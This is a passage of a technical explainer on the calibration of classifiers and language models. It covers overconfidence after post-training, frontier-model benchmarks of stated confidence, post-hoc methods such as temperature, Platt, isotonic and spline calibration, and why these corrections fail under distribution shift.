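With $a = 0.6$, this equals $0.4 + 0.2c$, which is highest when $c = 1$. The model therefore learns to give its preferred answer every time, with a confidence of 1, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time. Real RLHF rewards are more complicated, but Kadavath and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward.

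Grading can also distort what a model writes about its uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than admitting ignorance, so developers who optimize for these benchmarks encourage models to guess. Post-training may still be worth some loss of calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that it reduces the rate of false statements even as it worsens calibration.

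Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, looked for where in the network the change happens. They gave MMLU questions to the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and converted the output of each layer into provisional probabilities for the answer options.

When the base and post-trained versions chose the same answer, their provisional probabilities were similar through most of the network, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. Luo and colleagues call this confidence drift. When the versions chose different answers, their probabilities were close in the early layers and then split sharply at a middle layer, a pattern they call process drift. Confidence drift is consistent with the general overconfidence that a single temperature largely corrected in Anthropic's models. Process drift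 is harder to correct by comparison with the base model, because the base model's confidence then refers to a different answer. The comparison shows where in the network the two versions diverge, but not which part of post-training causes the divergence.

Overall calibration error can be large. Luo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108 for the post-trained Llama model, 0.167 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.238 for Gemma-3-27B. They calculated all three from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

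### Why fine-tuning on a small dataset causes overconfidence

Ordinary fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it also minimizes NLL, because it minimizes the loss on the training examples. A large model can soon classify every example in a small dataset correctly. Guo and colleagues explain that training can then reduce the loss further by making the model more confident.

Suppose the model already gives the true class $y$ the highest logit, and training multiplies all the logits by a number $s$. The loss on that example is

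$$\ell(s) = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-s(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr).$$

Every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so the loss keeps falling as $s$ grows and never reaches a minimum. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 1 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02.

Now suppose the model gives the same logits to new images but is right on only 80% of them, and the class with the second-highest logit is correct for the rest. Doubling the logits raises the average loss on the new images from 0.57 to 0.82. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the model goes from slightly to badly overconfident.

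A model trained on a large, varied dataset usually still gets some training examples wrong, and larger logits increase the loss on those examples, which limits how far the logits grow. A small dataset that the model fits perfectly provides no such limit. Weight decay can provide one because larger logits generally require larger weights, which may be why it improved calibration in Guo and colleagues' experiments. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but it doesn't by itself limit the size of the logits.

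Guo and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting while training a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100. Late in training, test NLL rose while the test error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping when NLL was lowest would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier.

They also fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet. With about 30 training images for each of 200 bird species, the ECE was 0.092. With about 41 for each of 196 types of car, it was 0.043, lower than the 0.055 of a ResNet trained on all of ImageNet. A small dataset therefore makes overconfidence more likely, but the difficulty of the task and other factors also matter.

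### Frontier models in 2026

Users of commercial models often cannot see token probabilities, so in recent tests researchers tend to ask models to state their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small post-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

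The strongest models are much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability that its answer was right. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 on the scale from 0 to 1.

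| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and exact words, and had a worse Brier score than models from Google's previous generation. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random with 25% confidence. Overconfidence is therefore still common, but post-training does not always cause it, at least in stated confidence.

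ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin, because they rank calibration by Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, and the top two models tied at 0.103. The Claude Opus models show why the measure matters. Between versions 4.1 and 4.5, the Brier score improved from 0.191 to 0.149, but ECE rose slightly, so the gain did not come from closing the gap between confidence and accuracy.

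The human comparison is also rough, because it comes from one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. All 15 models are older than today's strongest models. A test with 50 questions of each kind also cannot establish how a model behaves on a hospital's scans or a company's documents.

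## How does post-hoc calibration work, and why does it weaken when inputs shift?

Post-hoc calibration starts with a finished model and labelled examples that were not used to train it. Developers compare the model's confidence on these examples with how often it is right, fit a function that corrects the difference, and apply it to every later prediction. The methods differ mainly in how flexible this function is. They all depend on the training data, the calibration examples and the later data coming from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly.

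### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling fits one positive number, $T$. Developers run the model on the held-out examples and save the logits. They then search for the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the true labels after dividing every logit by $T$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_{i,k}/T}}.$$

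From then on, they divide the logits of each new input by this $T$ before applying the softmax.

For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model still predicts the first class, because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change accuracy. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it.

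The search is easy because NLL has a single minimum as a function of $1/T$. At that minimum,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{p}_{i,k}(T)\,z_{i,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,y_i}.$$

The left side is the average true-class logit expected under the model's probabilities, and the right side is the actual average. An overconfident model puts too much probability on its largest logits, which makes the left side too large, and raising $T$ reduces it. This single condition constrains only averages over the calibration examples, so it does not guarantee calibration at every confidence level. In practice, temperature scaling often comes close, and Guo and colleagues found the best $T$ within ten steps of a standard optimiser, in a fraction of a second.

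With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how predictions on different inputs rank by confidence. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 and logits of 2.57, 0 and 0 both give a confidence of 0.87, but with $T = 2$ the first falls to 0.67 and the second to 0.64, because the remaining probability is spread differently. The effect can be much larger with many classes. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), one group of decisions had a median confidence of 0.999 before temperature scaling, and afterwards the middle 80% had confidences between 0.41 and 0.93.

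### More flexible corrections

Platt scaling is older than temperature scaling and was designed for two classes. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the probability of the positive class with

$$\hat{q} = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $z$ is the model's logit for that class. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The extra number $b$ shifts every prediction towards one class. No temperature can move a probability of 0.5, for instance, but $b = -0.8$ turns it into 0.31 if the logit is zero. Two numbers need little data, and *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* adds a penalty that pulls $a$ towards 1 and $b$ towards 0, so that a handful of examples can't produce a drastic correction.

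Vector scaling and matrix scaling extend Platt scaling to more than two classes. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class, while matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the original logits. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose five answers with confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The answers at 0.65 and 0.75 are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. It maps 0.55 to 0, and both 0.85 and 0.95 to 1. Isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any rising shape if it has enough data, but here each probability of 1 is based on a single correct answer. One later mistake at either of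 those confidence levels would make the NLL infinite, so it is sensible to keep the output between, say, 0.01 and 0.99.

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on images and text. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in four of their tests.

| Task | Classes | Calibration examples | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 872 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
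| News articles | 20 | 2,259 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.091 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.048 | did not converge |

Isotonic regression did as well as temperature scaling with two classes but fell behind with more. The version tested fits a separate curve for each class, and 25,000 ImageNet photographs contain only about 25 examples of each. Isotonic regression can also change which class ranks highest, which lowers accuracy somewhat. Matrix scaling overfitted badly. Vector scaling can use a different multiplier for each class, but it learned nearly the same one for all of them and so amounted to temperature scaling. The miscalibration of these networks seems to have been simple enough to describe with one number.

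Later methods try to gain flexibility without fitting so many numbers. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes three sets of probabilities: the temperature-scaled ones, the original ones and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. The result is

$$\hat{q}_k = w_1\,\hat{p}_k(T) + w_2\,\hat{p}_k(1) + \frac{w_3}{K}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

That leaves three numbers to fit, and the predicted class stays the same. The uniform part helps with models that are occasionally wrong when almost certain. With two classes, $w_2 = 0.9$ and $w_3 = 0.1$, a confidence of 0.9999 becomes 0.95, and 0.80 becomes 0.77. Temperature scaling would need a $T$ of about 3.1 to lower 0.9999 to 0.95, which would also lower 0.80 to 0.61.

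Spline calibration fits a smooth curve instead of steps. In *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) sort the calibration examples from least to most confident. They then plot the running count of correct answers against the number of examples counted so far, with both divided by the total number of examples. The slope at each point is the accuracy at that confidence, because if the model is right 80% of the time there, the next 100 examples add about 80 correct answers. The raw plot is jagged, so they fit a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with six fixed points. For a new prediction, they find where its confidence would rank among the calibration examples and use the curve's slope there as the calibrated confidence.

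Estimating a slope takes more data than estimating one temperature. Gupta and colleagues recommend a calibration set in the thousands, and used between 5,000 and 25,000 images. Splines beat temperature scaling in nine of their 13 comparisons, measured by the largest gap between cumulative confidence and cumulative accuracy. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, temperature scaling removed most of the error, reducing that gap from 0.065 to 0.008, while splines reduced it to 0.004.

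### Language models, including closed ones

When a language model exposes its token probabilities, developers can choose a confidence signal based on them and correct it with any of these methods. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) applies this to maths questions. On GSMHard, a set of school-level problems with awkwardly large numbers, Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time, but the average probability of its final-answer tokens was far higher, giving an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.091, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.064.

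Ma and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples. Fifty were enough for a substantial improvement, though the easier datasets needed more than GSMHard for a stable one. They explain that overconfidence is hard to estimate from a sample with few mistakes. Llama was right 82% of the time on the easier GSM8K problems, so it would get about nine of 50 random questions wrong, compared with more than 30 on GSMHard. Qwen3-8B was right 96% of the time on GSM8K, so it would get two wrong on average. By this reasoning, a more accurate model needs a larger calibration set.

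Post-hoc calibration also works in principle for closed models that only state their confidence, because it needs just that number and a record of whether each answer was right. The correction treats "right" and "wrong" as two classes and converts a stated confidence $c$ into a logit, $\ln(c/(1-c))$. Developers have to cap a stated confidence of 100% because its logit is infinite. *Pinocchio* (2026), which is about black-box models, avoids this problem by fitting Platt's curve directly to the stated confidence.

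*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested post-hoc calibration on eleven open models, using only their stated confidence and 200 labelled questions per task. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

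With two classes, raising the temperature $T$ pulls a stated confidence above 0.5 towards 0.5 but never below it. If a model's stated confidence is always above 0.5 but only a quarter of its answers are right, temperature scaling leaves a calibration error of at least 0.25. Platt scaling avoids this limit because its added constant $b$ can move the confidence below 0.5. The problem doesn't arise in the same way with the probabilities of four answer letters, because a high temperature pulls those towards 0.25.

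Platt scaling did not change the order of Gemma3-1B's answers, so its AUROC stayed at 0.516, barely better than chance. Isotonic regression can lose information because it merges neighbouring values. In Shen's tests, the models used about 20 different confidence values on average, and isotonic regression reduced these to about five. Merging matters more for stated confidence than for token probabilities because models already tend to state a few round numbers. If a model gives 200 answers a confidence of 95, no correction based on that number alone can separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. *Pinocchio* therefore also tests a version that adds response length as a second input.

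Some models express confidence only in phrases such as "probably". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) converts the wording into a distribution of probabilities, because readers interpret the same wording differently, and then corrects the distribution's mean. In its experiments, Platt scaling consistently did better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Temperature scaling's success with image classifiers is therefore a poor guide to which correction suits confidence expressed in words.

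### Why a correction fitted on the source fails on the target

Take a model that chooses between two classes, gives every prediction the same confidence $c$, and is right with probability $a$. The temperature that makes its confidence equal its accuracy is

$$T = \frac{\ln\bigl(c/(1-c)\bigr)}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

A temperature fitted on source data stays correct on target data only if this ratio is the same for both. Shift usually changes both confidence and accuracy, and there is no general reason to expect the changes to match.

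Suppose the model has 0.95 confidence and 0.85 accuracy on the source. The best temperature is about 1.7. On the target, confidence falls to 0.90 and accuracy to 0.60. Temperature scaling lowers the target confidence to 0.78, which reduces overconfidence from 0.30 to 0.18. Calibrating the model on the target would require a temperature of about 5.4. The correction helps, but anyone who relied on the good source result would badly overestimate the model's reliability on the target.

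Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. Suppose another model is underconfident on the source, with confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.85. The best temperature is then about 0.63, which raises confidence. On the target, the model has confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.70, so it is already almost perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling raises its confidence to 0.82, and the calibration error grows from 0.02 to about 0.12.

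Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration when the new data is easier than the data used to fit the temperature. On the easy data, the temperature of 5.4 fitted on the hard data lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.63, although the model is right 85% of the time. The correction therefore changes the model from overconfident by 0.10 to underconfident by 0.22.

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes the usual failure to a difference in difficulty, because shifted test sets tend to be harder than the calibration set and so need a different correction. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression or splines, do not solve this. They would fit the relationship between confidence and accuracy more closely on the source data, but that relationship is different on the target data.

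Ma and colleagues tested shifts in difficulty in both directions on maths problems. When they fitted isotonic regression to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on GSM8K and applied it to the harder GSMHard, ECE fell by 0.209, from 0.622 to about 0.41. That is still very large compared with the 0.064 they reached using labels from GSMHard itself. A correction fitted on GSMHard and applied to GSM8K raised ECE by 0.189.

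Corrections transferred between models were just as erratic. One fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSMHard worked well for Llama on the same dataset. But on GSM8K, the temperature fitted to Qwen raised Llama's ECE by 0.658, to about 0.82. Llama's accuracy was also 0.82, so its ECE would be about this high if its confidence had dropped to nearly zero. That is plausible, because a high temperature spreads the softmax probability over the model's entire vocabulary.

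Another difficulty is that a model's stated confidence may hardly change when inputs shift. In Shen's experiments, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The best temperature therefore depended mostly on accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on the school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the cases that temperature scaling could fix, a single temperature for all models and tasks left an average ECE of 0.157. A separate temperature for each task made almost no difference, but one for each model-task pair reduced the error to 0.072.

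Confidence thresholds also transferred poorly. Shen chose thresholds that kept the error rate on the science questions at or below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on TruthfulQA was about 50%, and fitting a separate temperature for each task did not lower it. The model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough.

A correction that looks excellent before deployment can later leave a model worse calibrated than if it had not been corrected. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method based on token probabilities had a low expected calibration error (ECE) on data similar to what it was fitted on, but on different maths datasets it was worse calibrated than the raw token probabilities.

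In a less dramatic example, Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on clear satellite images, which improved calibration on other clear images. Under moderately heavy artificial cloud, temperature scaling no longer helped, though it did little harm. With scaling, average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pre-trained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose image models.

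Developers could fit a new temperature if they had enough labeled examples from the target. Otherwise, they need to make assumptions about the shift. For instance, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that reweighting the source examples can work under covariate shift, but only if the source covers the kinds of inputs found in the target.

### When better image models are underconfident

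Several strong image classifiers behave much like the underconfident model in the example, although most work on calibration has been about overconfidence. Hekler and colleagues (2025) compared six families of pre-trained image models on ImageNet. They counted ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the related Swin transformer as traditional designs, and ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT as the current generation. EVA and BEiT are transformers pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images, while ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, like ResNet, with some features borrowed from transformers.

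The researchers set aside a tenth of the ImageNet validation images to fit temperature scaling, ensemble temperature scaling, isotonic regression and splines. For isotonic regression, they fitted one curve to all the classes together, which avoids having too few examples per class. They then tested the models on the remaining images and on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 came from 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The other two were ImageNet-V2, newer photographs collected in the same way as the original, and ImageNet-A, natural photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

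On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but had higher ECE because they were underconfident. Post-hoc calibration corrected most of this, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, for example, but no method had much effect on Swin. Isotonic regression and splines generally did better than the two temperature methods.

As the corruption grew stronger, the traditional models' ECE rose, as expected. The newer models' ECE fell, even though they made more mistakes, because their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence, which offset some of their underconfidence. This offset was a coincidence and does not mean that the models' confidence had become a better guide to when they were wrong. A correction that removes the underconfidence on ordinary images also removes the offset.

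Test results confirm this. At the highest level of corruption, post-hoc calibration left EVA's ECE 0.034 higher than without it. The correction worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, a milder shift. For at least one of the other newer models, it improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and the Vision Transformer improved more consistently on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A. Their results match the worked example of the overconfident model, where a correction in the right direction helps even when it is far too weak.

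Isotonic regression and splines are more flexible than the temperature methods, but their lead also shrank as the shift grew. For the Vision Transformer under the strongest corruption, both temperature methods did better. A model can still be a good choice when post-hoc calibration harms its calibration, because the newer models still had lower ECE than the traditional ones afterward, even on ImageNet-A.

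The study cannot show what made the newer models underconfident, because it used one trained model from each family on ImageNet, and these models differed in pre-training data and methods as well as design. For example, all three newer models were pre-trained on images from about 22,000 classes, whereas the ResNet and Swin models were trained on only the usual 1,000.

The biomedical tests suggest that training strongly affected calibration. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT models on four datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, about 109,000 retinal scans and about 5,600 chest X-rays of children. ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were the most accurate and the best calibrated on all four, whereas on ImageNet the more accurate models had been worse calibrated.

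Post-hoc calibration worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version replaced isotonic regression and splines as the most reliable methods. Small calibration sets may partly explain this, at least for the breast images, where very few examples are available for fitting a flexible curve. Hekler and colleagues suggest that methods developed on everyday photographs may transfer poorly to medical images.

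Hekler and colleagues tested distribution shift on the skin photographs with 15 corruptions at five strengths. Some were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated problems in clinics, such as black corners or written characters on the image. ECE rose along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's calibration deteriorated least, while ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE overall. On ImageNet, the newer models' calibration had improved under shift, but this improvement disappeared after fine-tuning on medical images. The researchers think the improvement came from pre-training on huge numbers of similar web photographs, an advantage that a hospital with a few thousand scans cannot count on.

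## What extra information can make post-hoc calibration hold under shift?

A correction fitted on source data fails when confidence and accuracy are related differently on the target data. To do better, developers need extra information, such as a guess about how inputs will change, signals from inside the model, labelled data from several domains, unlabelled target inputs, or a few target labels. They have to make more assumptions when they know less about the target.

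### Harder calibration data and altered test images

In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021), Tomani, Gruber and colleagues proposed adding noise to the calibration images. For each image, they randomly pick one of ten noise levels, which are set so that the model's accuracy falls in even steps from normal to chance. They then fit temperature scaling, isotonic regression or another standard correction to the noisy images and their original labels.

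The researchers tested this on other distortions, such as rotation, zoom and blur. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.176 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.083 with the noisy version. Noise improved isotonic regression for all eleven networks in the study, but it improved temperature scaling for only some. On ImageNet, noise lowered temperature scaling's ECE from 0.135 to 0.074 for one network but raised it from 0.045 to 0.093 for another.

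Noise can also harm calibration on ordinary images, because a correction fitted to harder data may be too strong for them. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, report that such a correction left unshifted data worse calibrated than no correction. However, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues found that some of these corrections remained competitive on unshifted data.

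Test-time augmentation alters the new image instead of the calibration set. In *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, Hekler, Brinker and Buettner make four copies of each image, with small random changes such as rotation, zoom or brightness. They average the model's logits over all five versions, then apply a correction fitted in the usual way. Averaging lowers confidence when the model's answer depends on details that shouldn't matter. For example, if a two-class model's top logit leads by 4 on the original image, its confidence is 0.98. If that class's lead is 3, 1, 0.5 and −1 on the copies, the average lead is 1.5 and the confidence falls to 0.82.

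The researchers trained nine networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, using images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, and tested them on images from New York and Sydney. Augmentation improved the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) at both sites. The results for a ResNet-34 on the 830 New York images show how much error remained:

| | Answers with confidence above 0.95 | Share correct |
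|---|---|---|
| No correction | 666 | 74% |
| Temperature scaling | 130 | 84% |
| Temperature scaling with augmentation | 119 | 86% |

Temperature scaling produced most of the improvement, but even the best version was well below 95% accuracy. If a clinic let the model act alone when its confidence was above 0.95, about one in seven of those cases would still be wrong. Augmentation helped more at a threshold of 0.80, where both corrected versions answered 540 cases and accuracy rose from 75% to 79%. Augmentation also requires about five times as much computation per prediction.

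### Corrections that depend on the input

A single temperature lowers confidence on clear and blurred images alike. Several methods instead give each input its own temperature, based on what the model computes for it.

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, train a small network to set a temperature for each input. The network uses the model's features, the numbers the model computes just before the logits. The method compresses these features and arranges them into one cluster per class. Inputs that the model misclassifies tend to lie far from the cluster centres, so the network can learn to assign them higher temperatures. Training takes about a minute on held-out labelled examples.

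On corrupted CIFAR images, this was only slightly better than a single temperature. For networks with standard training, ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.109 in one of four comparisons and by less than 0.002 in the other three. Even the largest gain was no bigger than the variation between training runs. One likely reason is that the network learns only from ordinary images, so it has to extrapolate to corrupted ones.

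Density-aware calibration measures how unfamiliar an input is more directly. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, store the model's features for its training images at several layers. For a new image $x$, they compute the distance $s_l(x)$ at each layer $l$ to one of its nearest training images, such as the 50th nearest for CIFAR-10. They then divide the logits by

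$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0.$$

The method fits the weights on ordinary held-out images by minimizing squared error. Because no weight can be negative, the divisor never decreases as an image moves further from the training data. The method then applies a standard calibration method, such as temperature scaling or splines, to the rescaled logits.

The researchers averaged ECE over clean ImageNet photographs and five levels of corruption. For a ResNet-152, adding density-aware calibration to temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.045 to 0.035. For a ResNet pre-trained on a larger image collection, the lowest ECE was 0.066 with a standard correction alone and 0.038 with density-aware calibration added. A Vision Transformer was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling alone raised this to 0.042, while the best combination with density-aware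 calibration lowered it to 0.033. The fitted weights were largest for a few earlier layers and never for the logits, which suggests that methods using only the logits miss useful information.

Kim and Kwon's method needs only the logits. They compute a number called the free energy:

$$F(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but the energy keeps it. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 14, 12 and 11, about 0.84, but their energies are −4.2 and −14.2. Training tends to give familiar inputs lower energy. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of the model's correct answers and another to those of its wrong answers. The temperature for a new input is then

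$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{correct}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x)),$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature, $P_{\text{correct}}$ and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ are the heights of the two curves, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two more fitted numbers.

The extra information comes from images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as house numbers or textures. Every answer the model gives for these images is wrong, so they show which energies it produces on unfamiliar inputs. Kim and Kwon used only 100 such images for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 3,500 for ImageNet, alongside thousands of ordinary calibration images.

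For a DenseNet-201 on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average ECE was 0.093 with temperature scaling, 0.058 with the best of the other standard methods and 0.045 with energy-based calibration. On ImageNet, energy-based calibration lowered ECE less, from 0.055 with temperature scaling to 0.049. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was 0.060, compared with 0.085 for the best combination of density-aware calibration with an existing method, but the two were almost tied on ImageNet. These comparisons come from the methods' developers, though Roschewitz and colleagues have since tested energy-based and density-aware calibration independently.

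The temperature formula can fail to adjust for inputs that are unlike both the ordinary images and the unrelated ones. If an input's energy is far from both bell curves, both heights are close to zero and the temperature returns to $T_0$.

All of these input-dependent methods need the logits or features, which developers of closed models often withhold. They also assume that the logits or features differ for inputs on which the model is less reliable. If the correct diagnosis for a familiar-looking X-ray changes, its features and energy stay the same, so the methods assign it the same temperature.

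### Labelled data from several domains

A hospital network may have labelled scans from several sites and want a correction that works at a new one. Fitting a single temperature to the pooled scans can make calibration look good on average even when it is poor at every site. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the differences between sites to learn how the right temperature depends on the input.

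They first fit a separate temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on each domain $k$. They then label every example with its domain's temperature and fit a linear regression from the model's features $\Psi(x)$ to that number:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \sum_i \bigl(\Psi(x_{i,k})^\top \theta - \hat{T}_k\bigr)^2.$$

The temperature for a new input $x$ is $\Psi(x)^\top\hat{\theta}$, so computing it doesn't require knowing which domain the input came from. If blurred scans needed a temperature of 3 at one site and clear scans needed 1.5 at another, a blurred scan from a new site should get a temperature near 3.

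The largest gains came on microscope images of cells from different experiments. The researchers fitted the correction on four experiments and tested it on 14 others. For a ResNet-50, average ECE on the unseen experiments was 0.262 without correction, 0.138 with one pooled temperature and 0.053 with multi-domain temperature scaling. The gain over a pooled temperature was smaller on unseen ImageNet corruptions, where ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.046, and for a Vision Transformer only from 0.040 to 0.039.

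Multi-domain scaling should work best when the new domain resembles the old ones or a mixture of them. Labelled scans from four hospitals with similar scanners give little information about a fifth hospital with a very different scanner, even if there are many scans.

### Unlabelled inputs from the target

Developers can often collect target inputs long before anyone labels them. Under covariate shift, these inputs can show which source examples matter most. Let $p$ be the source distribution, $q$ the target distribution and $\ell(x,y)$ the loss that the correction should minimize, such as NLL. The average loss on the target is

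$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] &= \sum_x q(x)\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\\
&= \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Importance weighting fits the temperature on labelled source examples, but multiplies each example's loss by $w(x)$. An input that is three times as common in the target data as in the source data counts three times as much.

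The step from the first line to the second replaces $q(y\mid x)$ with $p(y\mid x)$, which requires that the labels for a given input follow the same distribution in the source and the target. The step also divides by $p(x)$, which requires overlapping support, meaning that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source.

Take the earlier hospital with two scanners, where predictions at a confidence of 0.8 are right 90% of the time for the first machine and 70% for the second. If the first machine's share of scans falls from half on the source to 10% on the target, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The weighted accuracy is

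$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.7 = 0.72,$$

which is the model's accuracy on the target at that confidence, found without any target labels. But if the hospital buys a third kind of machine, no weighting of the old scans can show how the model performs on the new ones.

In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an input a probability $g$ of coming from the source, the weight is $(1-g)/g$. An input with $g = 0.1$ gets a weight of 9. As $g$ approaches zero, the weight grows without limit, so a small mistake by the classifier can have a large effect. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the target calibration error that multiplies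 the classifier's error by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. For $U = 9$, that factor is 10,000, though the actual calibration error can be far smaller than the bound.

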